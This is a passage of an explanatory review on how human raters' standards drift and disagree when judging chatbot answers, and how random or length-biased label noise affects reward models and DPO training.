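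A higher threshold can change the share of wins or leave it flat. Suppose the stronger of two models gets 40 of the 60 votes that pick a winner. Visitors then become stricter, and 12 of the 60 votes turn into "both are bad". If the stronger model loses 8 votes and the weaker one loses 4, the stronger model still wins 67% of the rest. If each loses 6, the stronger model's share rises to 71%. The flat trend in 2024 is therefore informative, although it pools many pairs and could hide changes in opposite directions.

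### Stricter voters or different voters?

Researchers who study online reviews often attribute a product's falling ratings to a change in who writes the reviews, since early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones. Arena could similarly have attracted enthusiasts in 2023 and sceptics in 2024. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving each voter a separate baseline as well, so that only changes in an individual's voting counted. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. When they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair of models at least a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, but this figure is less precise because it comes from only 11,642 votes.

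Some of this rise may come from practice. In the same calendar month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to press "both are bad" on the same pair of models. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier votes, the rise within voters fell from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month.

The log identifies voters by a code derived from their network address, which a household or an office can share. A change that looks like one person becoming stricter could therefore come from two people with different standards. The voters who returned over at least a month were also unusually active, making up 6% of the addresses but casting 29% of the votes on unchanged models.

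Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. Looking only at each voter's first recorded vote, Chen and colleagues found that the chance of a "both are bad" verdict on the same pair rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. A first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than one in May 2023. The later newcomers may have raised their standards by using better chatbots elsewhere. They may also have been different kinds of people from the early visitors, in which case the rater pool changed and no individual's standards needed to change. In either case, if a developer pools the votes, the later ones are harsher.

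### Prompts, models and the interface

Chen and colleagues also tested explanations that don't involve the voters. For each one, they either repeated the analysis on parts of the data where it should matter less or adjusted for it directly.

| Possible cause | Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | All, adjusted for language, code, mathematics and difficulty tags | 1.63 |
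| Different prompts | Easy English prompts without follow-up messages | 1.30 |
| Different prompts | Prompts that recur often | 1.61, with a standard error of 0.96 |
| Models served differently | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models served differently | Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| New page layout | Within periods between major changes to the page | 2.61 |
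| New page layout | Within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 |
| Burst of traffic in the last week | All except that week | 1.56 |
| A few very active voters | All except the most active 1% | 1.65 |

The rise appears in every row, but some of the tests are stronger than others. The public log contains only descriptions, such as the language and a set of difficulty tags that a language model assigned afterwards, and not the text of the prompts or answers. Visitors may have asked harder questions in 2024 because they had learned what chatbots could do, and the tags might not capture the difference. The recurring prompts come closest to holding the questions fixed, but they received too few votes to rule out chance.

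Chen and colleagues estimated that unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole rise. The recorded features explain about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair, and the estimate assumes that a complete description of the prompts would explain only 2.6%. If a complete description would explain 10%, the unrecorded features would need to matter only 2.7 times as much. Changes in the prompts could therefore still explain part of the rise.

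A fixed model can also behave differently if the company changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of its answers. Of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked, only eight gave answers of stable length, and the rise among those eight was about two thirds of the overall rise. But those eight covered different months from the rest, so the gap doesn't measure how much the companies' changes mattered.

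Chen and colleagues looked at eighteen unchanged models with many votes and found a clear rise for seventeen of them. Each model's rise was mostly predictable from the votes on the others. Separate changes by many companies would be unlikely to line up so well, so the cause was probably something the models had in common, such as the voters, their prompts or the site. This is somewhat reassuring, because a shared shift is easier to correct by comparison with unchanged models.

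### Why did the verdicts become harsher?

Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge each chatbot by the standard of the chatbots they have used. The psychologist Harry Helson set out a general version of this idea in a 1964 book. In his adaptation-level theory, people judge things against a reference that combines their past experiences. As chatbots improve, the reference rises and an unchanged chatbot seems worse.

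The theory fits the general pattern, but the evidence for it is indirect. The log doesn't record which other chatbots people had used. The average quality of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily in the same period would fit the votes equally well. New top models had mixed effects. "Both are bad" votes rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o appeared and fell by 1.3 when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo did. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make visitors harsher in the next, although a reference point built up over months would barely change after one example.

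The votes also can't show whether people raised their thresholds or read more carefully. Suppose the long necklace answer contains a false statement about silver. A visitor who accepted it in 2023 might reject it in 2024 because they now expect more from any answer, or because they noticed the false statement. Of the two changes, only closer reading would make the later vote a better guide to accuracy. Chen and colleagues propose using answers with known flaws to separate the two explanations. They also suggest an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

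Standards don't always rise. Chen and colleagues contrast their results with those of Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden, who found that average feedback scores on an online labour market rose sharply without a matching improvement in quality.

### Criteria that change during grading

Arena leaves visitors to choose their own standards. Developers' standards can still drift when they write their criteria down first, and Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed why in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine people who build software with language models use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and looks for automatic checks that match those grades. Most participants kept the task the researchers provided, in which a model had to extract up to three well-known entities from a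 tweet and describe each in a sentence.

In a study by Shankar and colleagues, participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out those criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift. Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and several went back to change earlier grades.

Participants also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two started by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this only of most entities. An output with two proper nouns and one common noun would fail the original rule and pass the revised one, so their standard became more lenient. Another participant noticed that some outputs copied a hashtag while others named the company behind it, and had to reconsider which was acceptable, saying, "I think it's hard to know until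 you see it."

One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to match their earlier grades. If someone does this in a retest, their ratings look more reliable but are no longer a good record of what they think.

Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would have, because people were adjusting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model can produce new kinds of output. They compare the participants to teachers, who often revise a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong.

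The study shows how criteria can change but not how often they do, since it involved only nine people and the researchers didn't count how many grades the changes affected. The participants were also deciding what they themselves wanted, whereas hired raters usually receive their criteria from the developer. But the developer's criteria can change in the same way, and it can send out new guidelines halfway through a project. Votes that were correct when they were cast may then be errors under the new guidelines.

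### Rater drift in exams

Exam researchers have studied changes in marking for much longer, and they call the problem rater drift. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* cites six studies showing that raters' marking often changes from one sitting of a test to another.

Drift can also happen within a single session. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) studied a medical school exam in which examiners scored each student's performance of a clinical task from 6 to 27. Between live students, some examiners also scored videos of other students, and the researchers varied the order so that some saw a given video early in the session and others saw it late. Videos averaged 19.9 when they were among the first eight performances and 18.6 when they came later. Since the videos were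 the same, the examiners must have caused the difference.

The gap is small, at about 6% of the scale's range. The researchers also found no steady trend across all the scores that examiners gave during the exam, most of which were for live students. Later students might have performed better and hidden the examiners' growing strictness, or the effect might have been limited to the videos. It's impossible to tell which from the live scores alone.

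Earlier studies of live exams found drift in both directions. In one, scores rose by 8.8% over ten stations, and in another they were about 3% lower for the last students than for the first. A developer therefore can't assume that raters will always become stricter as they tire or gain experience.

Yeates and colleagues also tested whether examiners marked a performance lower after seeing strong students, or higher after seeing weak ones. Such contrast effects had appeared in earlier experiments, but Yeates and colleagues found none, which matches the result for consecutive comparisons on Arena.

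### A jump between two labelling sessions

A rater's standard may also change between sessions while staying constant within each one. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied "rather than", a phrase that many readers associate with AI writing. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of it in research papers and labelled the ones that annoyed them, without knowing which paper each sentence came from.

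For papers from 2026, one of the two annotators marked about 14 of 250 uses (5.6%) as annoying in the first batch and 40 of 400 (10.0%) in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the jump doesn't look like gradual fatigue. The team had analysed the first batch before labelling the second, which could have made the annotator more alert to the phrase. Chance may also have contributed, because the counts are small and the two batches contained different sentences. The other annotator's rate was 11.5% in the first batch and 11.6% in the second, but rose to 17.9% in a set they labelled later.

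Zamaraeva and colleagues secretly repeated 80 sentences for each annotator to check for drift. The annotator whose rate jumped gave the same label both times for 67 of them. But each repeat appeared in the same batch as the original, and this annotator's rate was steady within batches, so the repeats might not reveal a change between batches. To catch such a change, the researchers would have had to hide some sentences from the first batch in the second.

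### Could working conditions shift many raters at once?

Professional raters may work for the same contractor, with the same targets and the same supply of upsetting prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could shift many such raters' preferences in the same direction. They define a rater's state as the person's current feelings, attention and ability to regulate them.

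The researchers describe two ways this could happen. Workers might also label violent or abusive material and carry the strain into preference rating, or the preference task itself might include prompts about abuse, self-harm or other crises. In both cases, they predict that raters under strain would favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over those that move quickly to advice.

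In their simplest model, the share of votes for a comforting answer is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta,$$

where $p_0$ is the share without strain, $f$ is the fraction of ratings that people give under strain, and $\delta$ is how much strain changes the chance of preferring the comforting answer. If $p_0$ is 50%, strain affects 20% of ratings, and each of those is 15 percentage points more likely to favour the comforting answer, the overall share becomes 53%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't bring it back to 50%. Training could make a tilt like this larger or smaller.

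Shared conditions could also make the ratings less informative than the same number of independent ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard survey formula, which divides the effective sample size by $1 + (n-1)\rho$ when raters come in groups of $n$ and their answers have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This doesn't change the average tilt of 3 points, but makes it harder to measure. These numbers are all illustrative, and the researchers say nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

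The hypothesis is also untested. Most of the evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of such a shift in preference raters, or of its effect on any particular model. The Arena results don't provide that evidence, because Arena's voters are volunteers from the public who don't share an employer or a quota.

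A proper test would need records of who rated which prompts and when, and what each rater had worked on beforehand. Developers and their contractors may have these records but rarely publish them. The hypothesis would be more plausible if raters' preferences shifted as upsetting prompts accumulated during a session, and if colleagues under the same conditions shifted together. It would be less plausible if ratings stayed stable after researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and guidelines.

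Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose checking whether publicly available models give distressed users unusually comforting replies. This would be much weaker evidence because, as they recognise, a company may train its model to be warm on purpose. A more direct test would be to ask raters to judge the same saved answers before and after time off. Rest should ease strain, but raters who had become used to better chatbots would probably be just as hard to please when they came back.

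## When raters disagree, is it error or a difference in values?

People also disagree when they judge the same answers at the same time. If three raters choose the long necklace answer and a fourth chooses the short one, the fourth may have been careless or may simply like short answers. Standard measures of agreement can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

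$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs, and each votes for the left-hand answer half the time. By chance they would agree on 50 pairs. If they agree on 70, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4.

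Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) compared two automatic filters that flag controversial questions before they reach a chatbot. The filters agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions. But one flagged 1% of the questions and the other 13%, so they would have agreed on 86% by chance, and their kappa was 0.09.

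The weighted kappa that Zhang and colleagues report squares the gap between two scores, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. But no version of kappa shows why people disagree. Suppose every pair contains a short and a long answer in random order, and short answers get 70% of the votes. The raters could all prefer short answers but carelessly click on the long one 30% of the time, or they could be careful and have firm but different tastes. In either case, two raters drawn at random will agree on 58% of pairs on average. Chance agreement is 50% because the order is random, so the average kappa is 0.16.

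Comparing individual raters would separate the groups. Two careless raters would agree on about 58% of pairs, while two careful ones would agree on all of them or none. But this works only if the same people rate many of the same items. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 raters, and any two of them rarely judged the same answers.

### Ten possible causes

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets with kappas of 0.268 and 0.389. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

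The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes.

| Possible cause | What raters may have split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | Which valid interpretation to follow | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
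| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Claims that the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer introduced itself as a database server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both fit the request, and a rater could reasonably prefer either.

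Each column adds up to more than 160% because a pair can have several causes. The 24% for errors may therefore include pairs that also have other causes, and those other causes may contribute to more than 76% of disagreements. Raters may also notice the same false statement but disagree about how much it matters.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than mistakes. Their table is some evidence for this but can't fully establish it, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs. Two answers can differ in length even when the raters disagreed for another reason, and raters who skim or forget an instruction about padding can produce the same split as a difference in taste.

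Labelling the causes of disagreement also required judgement. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas for choosing exactly the same set of causes were 0.59 and 0.58. The samples are also small enough that a figure of 24% could easily be off by eight points. Taste is clearly involved in many disagreements, but the share caused by taste alone is unknown.

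### What reward models learn from split votes

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when people are split between them, or otherwise indicate the disagreement. To see whether standard models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained several on each dataset, starting from a small Llama 3 model, and tested them on 500 pairs held back from training.

One kind of reward model learned to predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5. When trained on the raters' combined scores, it gave the two answers scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most raters called it a tie. The average gap was 1.22 for diverging pairs and 1.34 for pairs where raters significantly preferred opposite answers, so the model favoured one answer almost as decisively when raters were sharply split as when they agreed.

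The researchers also tried training on individual votes instead of combined ones. This made the models less confident in general, but they still couldn't pick out the pairs that divided people. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model's average probability for its preferred answer fell from 79% to 67% on pairs with an agreed winner and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties.

Part of the difficulty is that a single score per answer can't represent a split. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the scores then has the distribution

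$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B\right),$$

where $\rho$ allows for the fact that a person tends to score similar answers alike. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more counts as a significant preference. Training adjusts the predictions to match the mix of verdicts that raters gave.

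Suppose the two means are equal. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences, half of them in each direction. A standard reward model would treat both cases the same.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each model identified pairs of answers that divided raters. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agree. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On MultiPref, a standard model trained on majority votes scored 0.458, while the model that predicts distributions scored 0.615. Predicting distributions did not reduce accuracy,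 as both models identified the preferred answer 66% of the time.

On HelpSteer2 the same method reached an AUROC of only 0.582. A variant that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, but was slightly less accurate about which answer people preferred. Even at 0.648, a model ranks the wrong pair as more divisive about 35% of the time. These models also learn only how widely ratings spread. Careless raters widen the spread too, so a high predicted variance isn't evidence that people value different things.

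AI judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner about as often when raters disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed on a winner (73.1%). When people were split over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A developer whose model consistently refuses borderline requests would lose points on a test scored this way, even where many people support the refusal.

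### Different wants or different readings?

Careful raters can disagree for two reasons that look the same in the votes. They may agree on what "helpful" means but want different things, or they may interpret the word differently, as informative, supportive or actionable.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have just lost their job. One answer lists the benefits they can claim, and the other offers sympathy. Two raters, Ana and Ben, are asked which answer is more helpful. Ana picks the list and Ben picks the sympathy. They might want different things after losing a job. Or they might both want sympathy, but Ana took "more helpful" to mean more informative.

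A developer could find out why Ana and Ben disagree by asking them narrower questions: which answer contains more practical information, which is more comforting, and which they would rather receive themselves. If they agree on all three, they probably interpret "helpful" differently. If they agree about the information and the comfort but would rather receive different answers, they want different things. If they disagree about which answer contains more practical information, one of them may have misread something.

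Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried part of this test in *JudgeProfile*. Seven people compared 21 pairs of answers that AI judges had disagreed about. Two people chose the same overall winner only 57.6% of the time, but they agreed 92.8% of the time about individual attributes, such as which answer was more specific. The sample is small and the researchers picked the cases, but the result suggests that people can see the same qualities in two answers and still weigh them differently. We can't tell from the weights alone whether people want different things or read the question differently.

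The researchers found a similar pattern among AI judges across 50,013 pairs of answers and 87 attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. That figure excludes comparisons where a judge was undecided or changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, which probably raises it. Agreement was much lower on some important attributes. These judges agreed only 64.2% of the time about which answer was more factually accurate, so some of their disagreements must have involved mistakes.

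Exam researchers also test for differential rater functioning, where a rater treats a particular question or group differently from what their general strictness would predict. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies this test to AI models and people rating hate speech. The models seemed to take the severe questionnaire items more literally than people did, but to apply the overall label "hate speech" more broadly. Researchers can use such a pattern to choose which items to ask raters about in interviews.

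Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedies differ. If people read the question differently, the developer should fix the question, perhaps by asking about information and comfort separately. If they want different things, a model could adapt to each user, or the developer would need a way to combine conflicting values. The wrong remedy can do harm. A model personalised to Ana's votes might give her lists when she wanted sympathy. If Ben wants sympathy, defining "helpful" as "practical" may get him to vote for the list, but the data will no longer show what he wants.

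### How much do better instructions help?

Some disagreement disappears when developers explain the task clearly. In a pilot of safety rules for mental-health chatbots, two raters disagreed about one of the checks. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) traces all their disagreements on that check to two questions of definition, which a clinician later settled in writing. The original rules allowed both raters' readings, so neither had been careless.

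Clear instructions can also teach laypeople to apply someone else's standard. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) describes a test of whether AI advice strays from the user's goal. Two lay raters scored 191 items after reading a description of each score and worked examples and completing a comprehension check. Their weighted kappas on the three scales were 0.89, 0.89 and 0.79, and they agreed about as closely with the researchers who had written the instructions. This is good evidence that raters can learn a developer's standard, but it doesn't show whether most users would share that standard.

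Judging an answer one sentence at a time can raise agreement on some criteria but not others. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked six physicians to judge answers to patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes by sentence. Judging by sentence raised agreement about correctness, measured with a version of kappa, from 0.74 to between 0.88 and 0.90. Agreement about relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, and agreement about whether the answer communicated risks stayed low with both methods. Raters can usually find a false claim within one sentence, but they need the whole answer to judge its relevance or notice that a warning is missing.

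Reported improvements in agreement can also come from discarding ratings. In HelpSteer2, the kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after Wang et al. and their contractor clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases. But they also removed raters who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest ratings of each answer. Dropping the most disputed items then raised kappa to 0.791. In total they excluded about half of the ratings, so it's impossible to tell how much the clearer guidelines contributed.

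Discarding ratings can greatly increase measured agreement, even when the instructions stay the same. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where raters compared the same answers directly, it raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. Suppose five raters give scores of −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. Keeping only the three closest scores leaves −2, −2 and −1, which all favour the first answer, although two of the five raters preferred the second.

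The same filtering makes it hard to tell whether experts agree more. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired people with relevant degrees to rate science questions and people with software experience to rate coding questions. The kappa was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for coding, compared with 0.896 for general questions. All three figures were calculated after filtering, which leaves little room for expertise to make a difference, and the specialists may have had harder questions. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that two of the four raters for each pair in MultiPref had a graduate degree in a relevant field, yet raters still diverged on 39% of pairs.

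Experts can also agree on the facts and disagree about what follows from them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that left out a legal citation. Three examiners and three AI judges all noticed the omission, but they gave the answer different marks because the regulations didn't cover this case. One examiner was strict and the other two lenient on all three disputed answers. Whoever writes the marking rules could end this disagreement, but only by deciding how many marks to deduct for a missing citation.

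Psychiatrists disagreed much more, even after training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a detailed rubric and a 90-minute practice session, then had each score 360 chatbot replies on eight criteria. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the replies. The correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

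The lowest figure was for how well a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. A colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and this psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. According to interviews, this was because the stricter psychiatrist gave high scores only if the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if it didn't claim to be providing therapy and suggested professional help.

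Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. They are partly right. If the rubric had specified whether the reminder was required, the scores would probably have been closer, but neither psychiatrist would have changed their view of what a chatbot ought to say. The low reliability also overstates the conflict somewhat, because this version of the intraclass correlation counts one rater being consistently stricter as disagreement. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from their own inconsistency.

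Pushing for agreement can make ratings less valid. Kraus and Kroll retell how a UCLA research team sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to make its raters agree. The raters agreed, but their categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* at the same level of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

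## How much random rating noise can model updates absorb?

Developers have to train models on votes without knowing which disagreements came from carelessness and which from taste. If the careless votes don't consistently favour one kind of answer, the number a model can absorb depends on the total number of votes, how close the answers are in quality, and how the developer uses the scores.

### What a single vote does

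Training a reward model means adjusting its scores so that the recorded votes become more probable. If a rater prefers answer $w$ to answer $l$, the standard loss is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry formula. The vote pushes the gap between the two scores in favour of $w$, with a force of

$$1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

This is the probability that the model had given to the opposite vote, so unexpected votes push harder.

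Suppose the short necklace answer scores 0.85 above the long one, which corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. A vote for the short answer raises the gap by 0.3 and a vote for the long one lowers it by 0.7, both multiplied by a step size that the developer sets. If 100 people split 70:30, the increases add up to 70 × 0.3 = 21 and the decreases to 30 × 0.7 = 21, so on average the votes leave the gap unchanged.

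Each vote still changes the model's gap by +0.03 or −0.07 when the step size is 0.1. If the developer applies the votes one at a time, the gap keeps fluctuating around 0.85 with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the predicted chance of a vote for the short answer typically varies between 65% and 74%. A step size of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.07. Developers usually average votes in batches and shrink the step size towards the end of training, and both reduce the fluctuation.

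A misclick does the most damage on an easy pair. If the model gives answer A a 99% chance of being preferred, a vote for A widens the score gap by 0.01 and a vote for B narrows it by 0.99, so it takes 99 correct votes to offset one wrong one. A language model also uses the same parameters for every pair, so a wrong vote shifts the scores of similar answers too, though correct votes on those answers can undo the shift.

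### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefer A, and each vote has the same chance $e$ of ending up on the wrong answer. A then receives the correctly recorded votes of those who prefer it, plus the flipped votes of those who don't:

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e.$$

If 90% of raters prefer response A to response B and 20% of votes flip at random, A's share of the recorded votes is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2, or 74%. The gap between the two responses' scores, in log-odds, falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still ranks higher. In general, if a share $p$ of raters prefers A and a share $e$ of votes flips, A's recorded share differs from one half by $(1-2e)(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$. This keeps the same sign as $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ as long as $e$ is below one half, so the order doesn't change. When $e$ is exactly one half, the difference is zero and every pair looks like a tie.

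Random flips shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. If 20% of votes are flipped, the gap for a 60% preference falls from 0.41 to 0.24, while the gap for a 99% preference falls from 4.60 to 1.35. No gap can exceed 1.39, even if everyone prefers the same answer. A reward model trained on these votes can still learn which answer is better, but it will barely distinguish a clear preference from an overwhelming one.

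The smaller gaps also weaken the later training. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and the penalty $\tau$ is 1. After training on the clean scores, it would give the better answer 90% of the time, compared with 74% after training on the noisy scores. The developer could restore the 90% by lowering $\tau$ to about 0.48, which strengthens the optimisation. But the model would then favour the better answer slightly too often on closer pairs, and it would be pushed harder towards any answers that the reward model overrates.

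Noise also increases the number of votes needed to identify the preferred answer in a close pair. If a fraction $e$ of votes is randomly flipped, reaching the same confidence takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many votes as it would without noise. That is 1.6 times as many with 10% of votes flipped, 2.8 with 20%, 6.3 with 30% and 25 with 40%.

A small number of votes can put two responses in the wrong order even when every vote is recorded accurately. If 55% of people prefer A, a single randomly chosen rater picks B 45% of the time. A majority of five raters still picks B about 41% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 16% of the time. If 20% of the votes are also flipped at random, a majority of five picks B about 44% of the time.

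Hiring five raters per pair therefore achieves little when the pair is close. But a reward model can also average across pairs. If a thousand pairs each contain a short and a long answer, one vote on each can reveal the overall preference for short answers, even though many individual labels will be wrong. Averaging works less well for a pair that has little in common with the others.

### Flipping labels on purpose

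Researchers have tested these effects by deliberately corrupting preference data. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They then generated pairs of answers with a much smaller language model, labelled the pairs according to those scores with error rates from 5% to 50%, and trained the smaller model on the labelled pairs with DPO.

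They measured the win rate, which is how often the large reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points of errors lowered it by 20 to 30. This fits the calculation above, in which added errors do more harm as the error rate rises. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it slightly worse when the labels were completely random.

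Gao and colleagues also compared errors that were equally likely on every pair with errors that were more likely on close pairs. Both types did similar harm, and the researchers concluded that the rate of errors matters more than the type. But none of the error types they tested favoured a particular feature, such as length.

Reward models seem even more resistant to rating noise if accuracy is the only measure. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lower figure can be close to chance. A model whose best accuracy was 70% would be right only 55% of the time, and guessing gives 50%. As the flip formula implies, the models' predicted probabilities also moved towards 50% but did not reverse.

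A reward model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its preferences change. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH, a set of human choices between chatbot answers that Anthropic released in 2022. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points, yet the model's preference reversed on 11% of pairs. Nearly as many pairs must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of these reversals might have occurred without the added noise, since training twice on the same data doesn't produce identical models. When the labels were pure noise, the model's scores followed the length of the answers, so a reward model can have a bias that it didn't learn from the labels.

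Random noise also lowers accuracy earlier on difficult comparisons than on easy ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, after replacing some of the training labels with random ones. Average accuracy fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% when a quarter were random and 75.7% when half were. With three quarters random, the model was still right on 87% of the ordinary chat comparisons but on only 55% of the hard ones. A random label is correct about half the time, so the share of labels flipped is roughly half the share replaced.

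These studies measured reward models. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how flipped labels affect the language model itself, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on 20,000 HH pairs. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. With ordinary DPO, the win rate was 84.5% with the original labels, 81.8% with 20% flipped and 79.6% with 40% flipped.

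In a similar experiment, DPO was much less robust than the 5-point loss from 40% flips suggests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on HH with DPO. Its win rate fell from 85.4% to 80.4% with 20% flips and to 69.8% with 40%. A smaller Qwen model's win rate fell from 75.4% to 68.2% and then 58.2% at the same flip rates.

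Nishimori and colleagues started from a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, which might write helpful answers whatever the preference labels were. Wang and colleagues started from a base model and compared its answers after preference training with those from before, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. With 40% of the labels flipped, the Llama model kept a little over half of its gain and the Qwen model kept about a third. Wang and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it shows how much of the labels' benefit survived.

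This tolerance depends on the errors being random. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), randomly flipping 40% of HH labels lowered DPO's accuracy from 63.3% to 57.0%, whereas flipping only 10% based on the answers' length lowered it to 51.7%.

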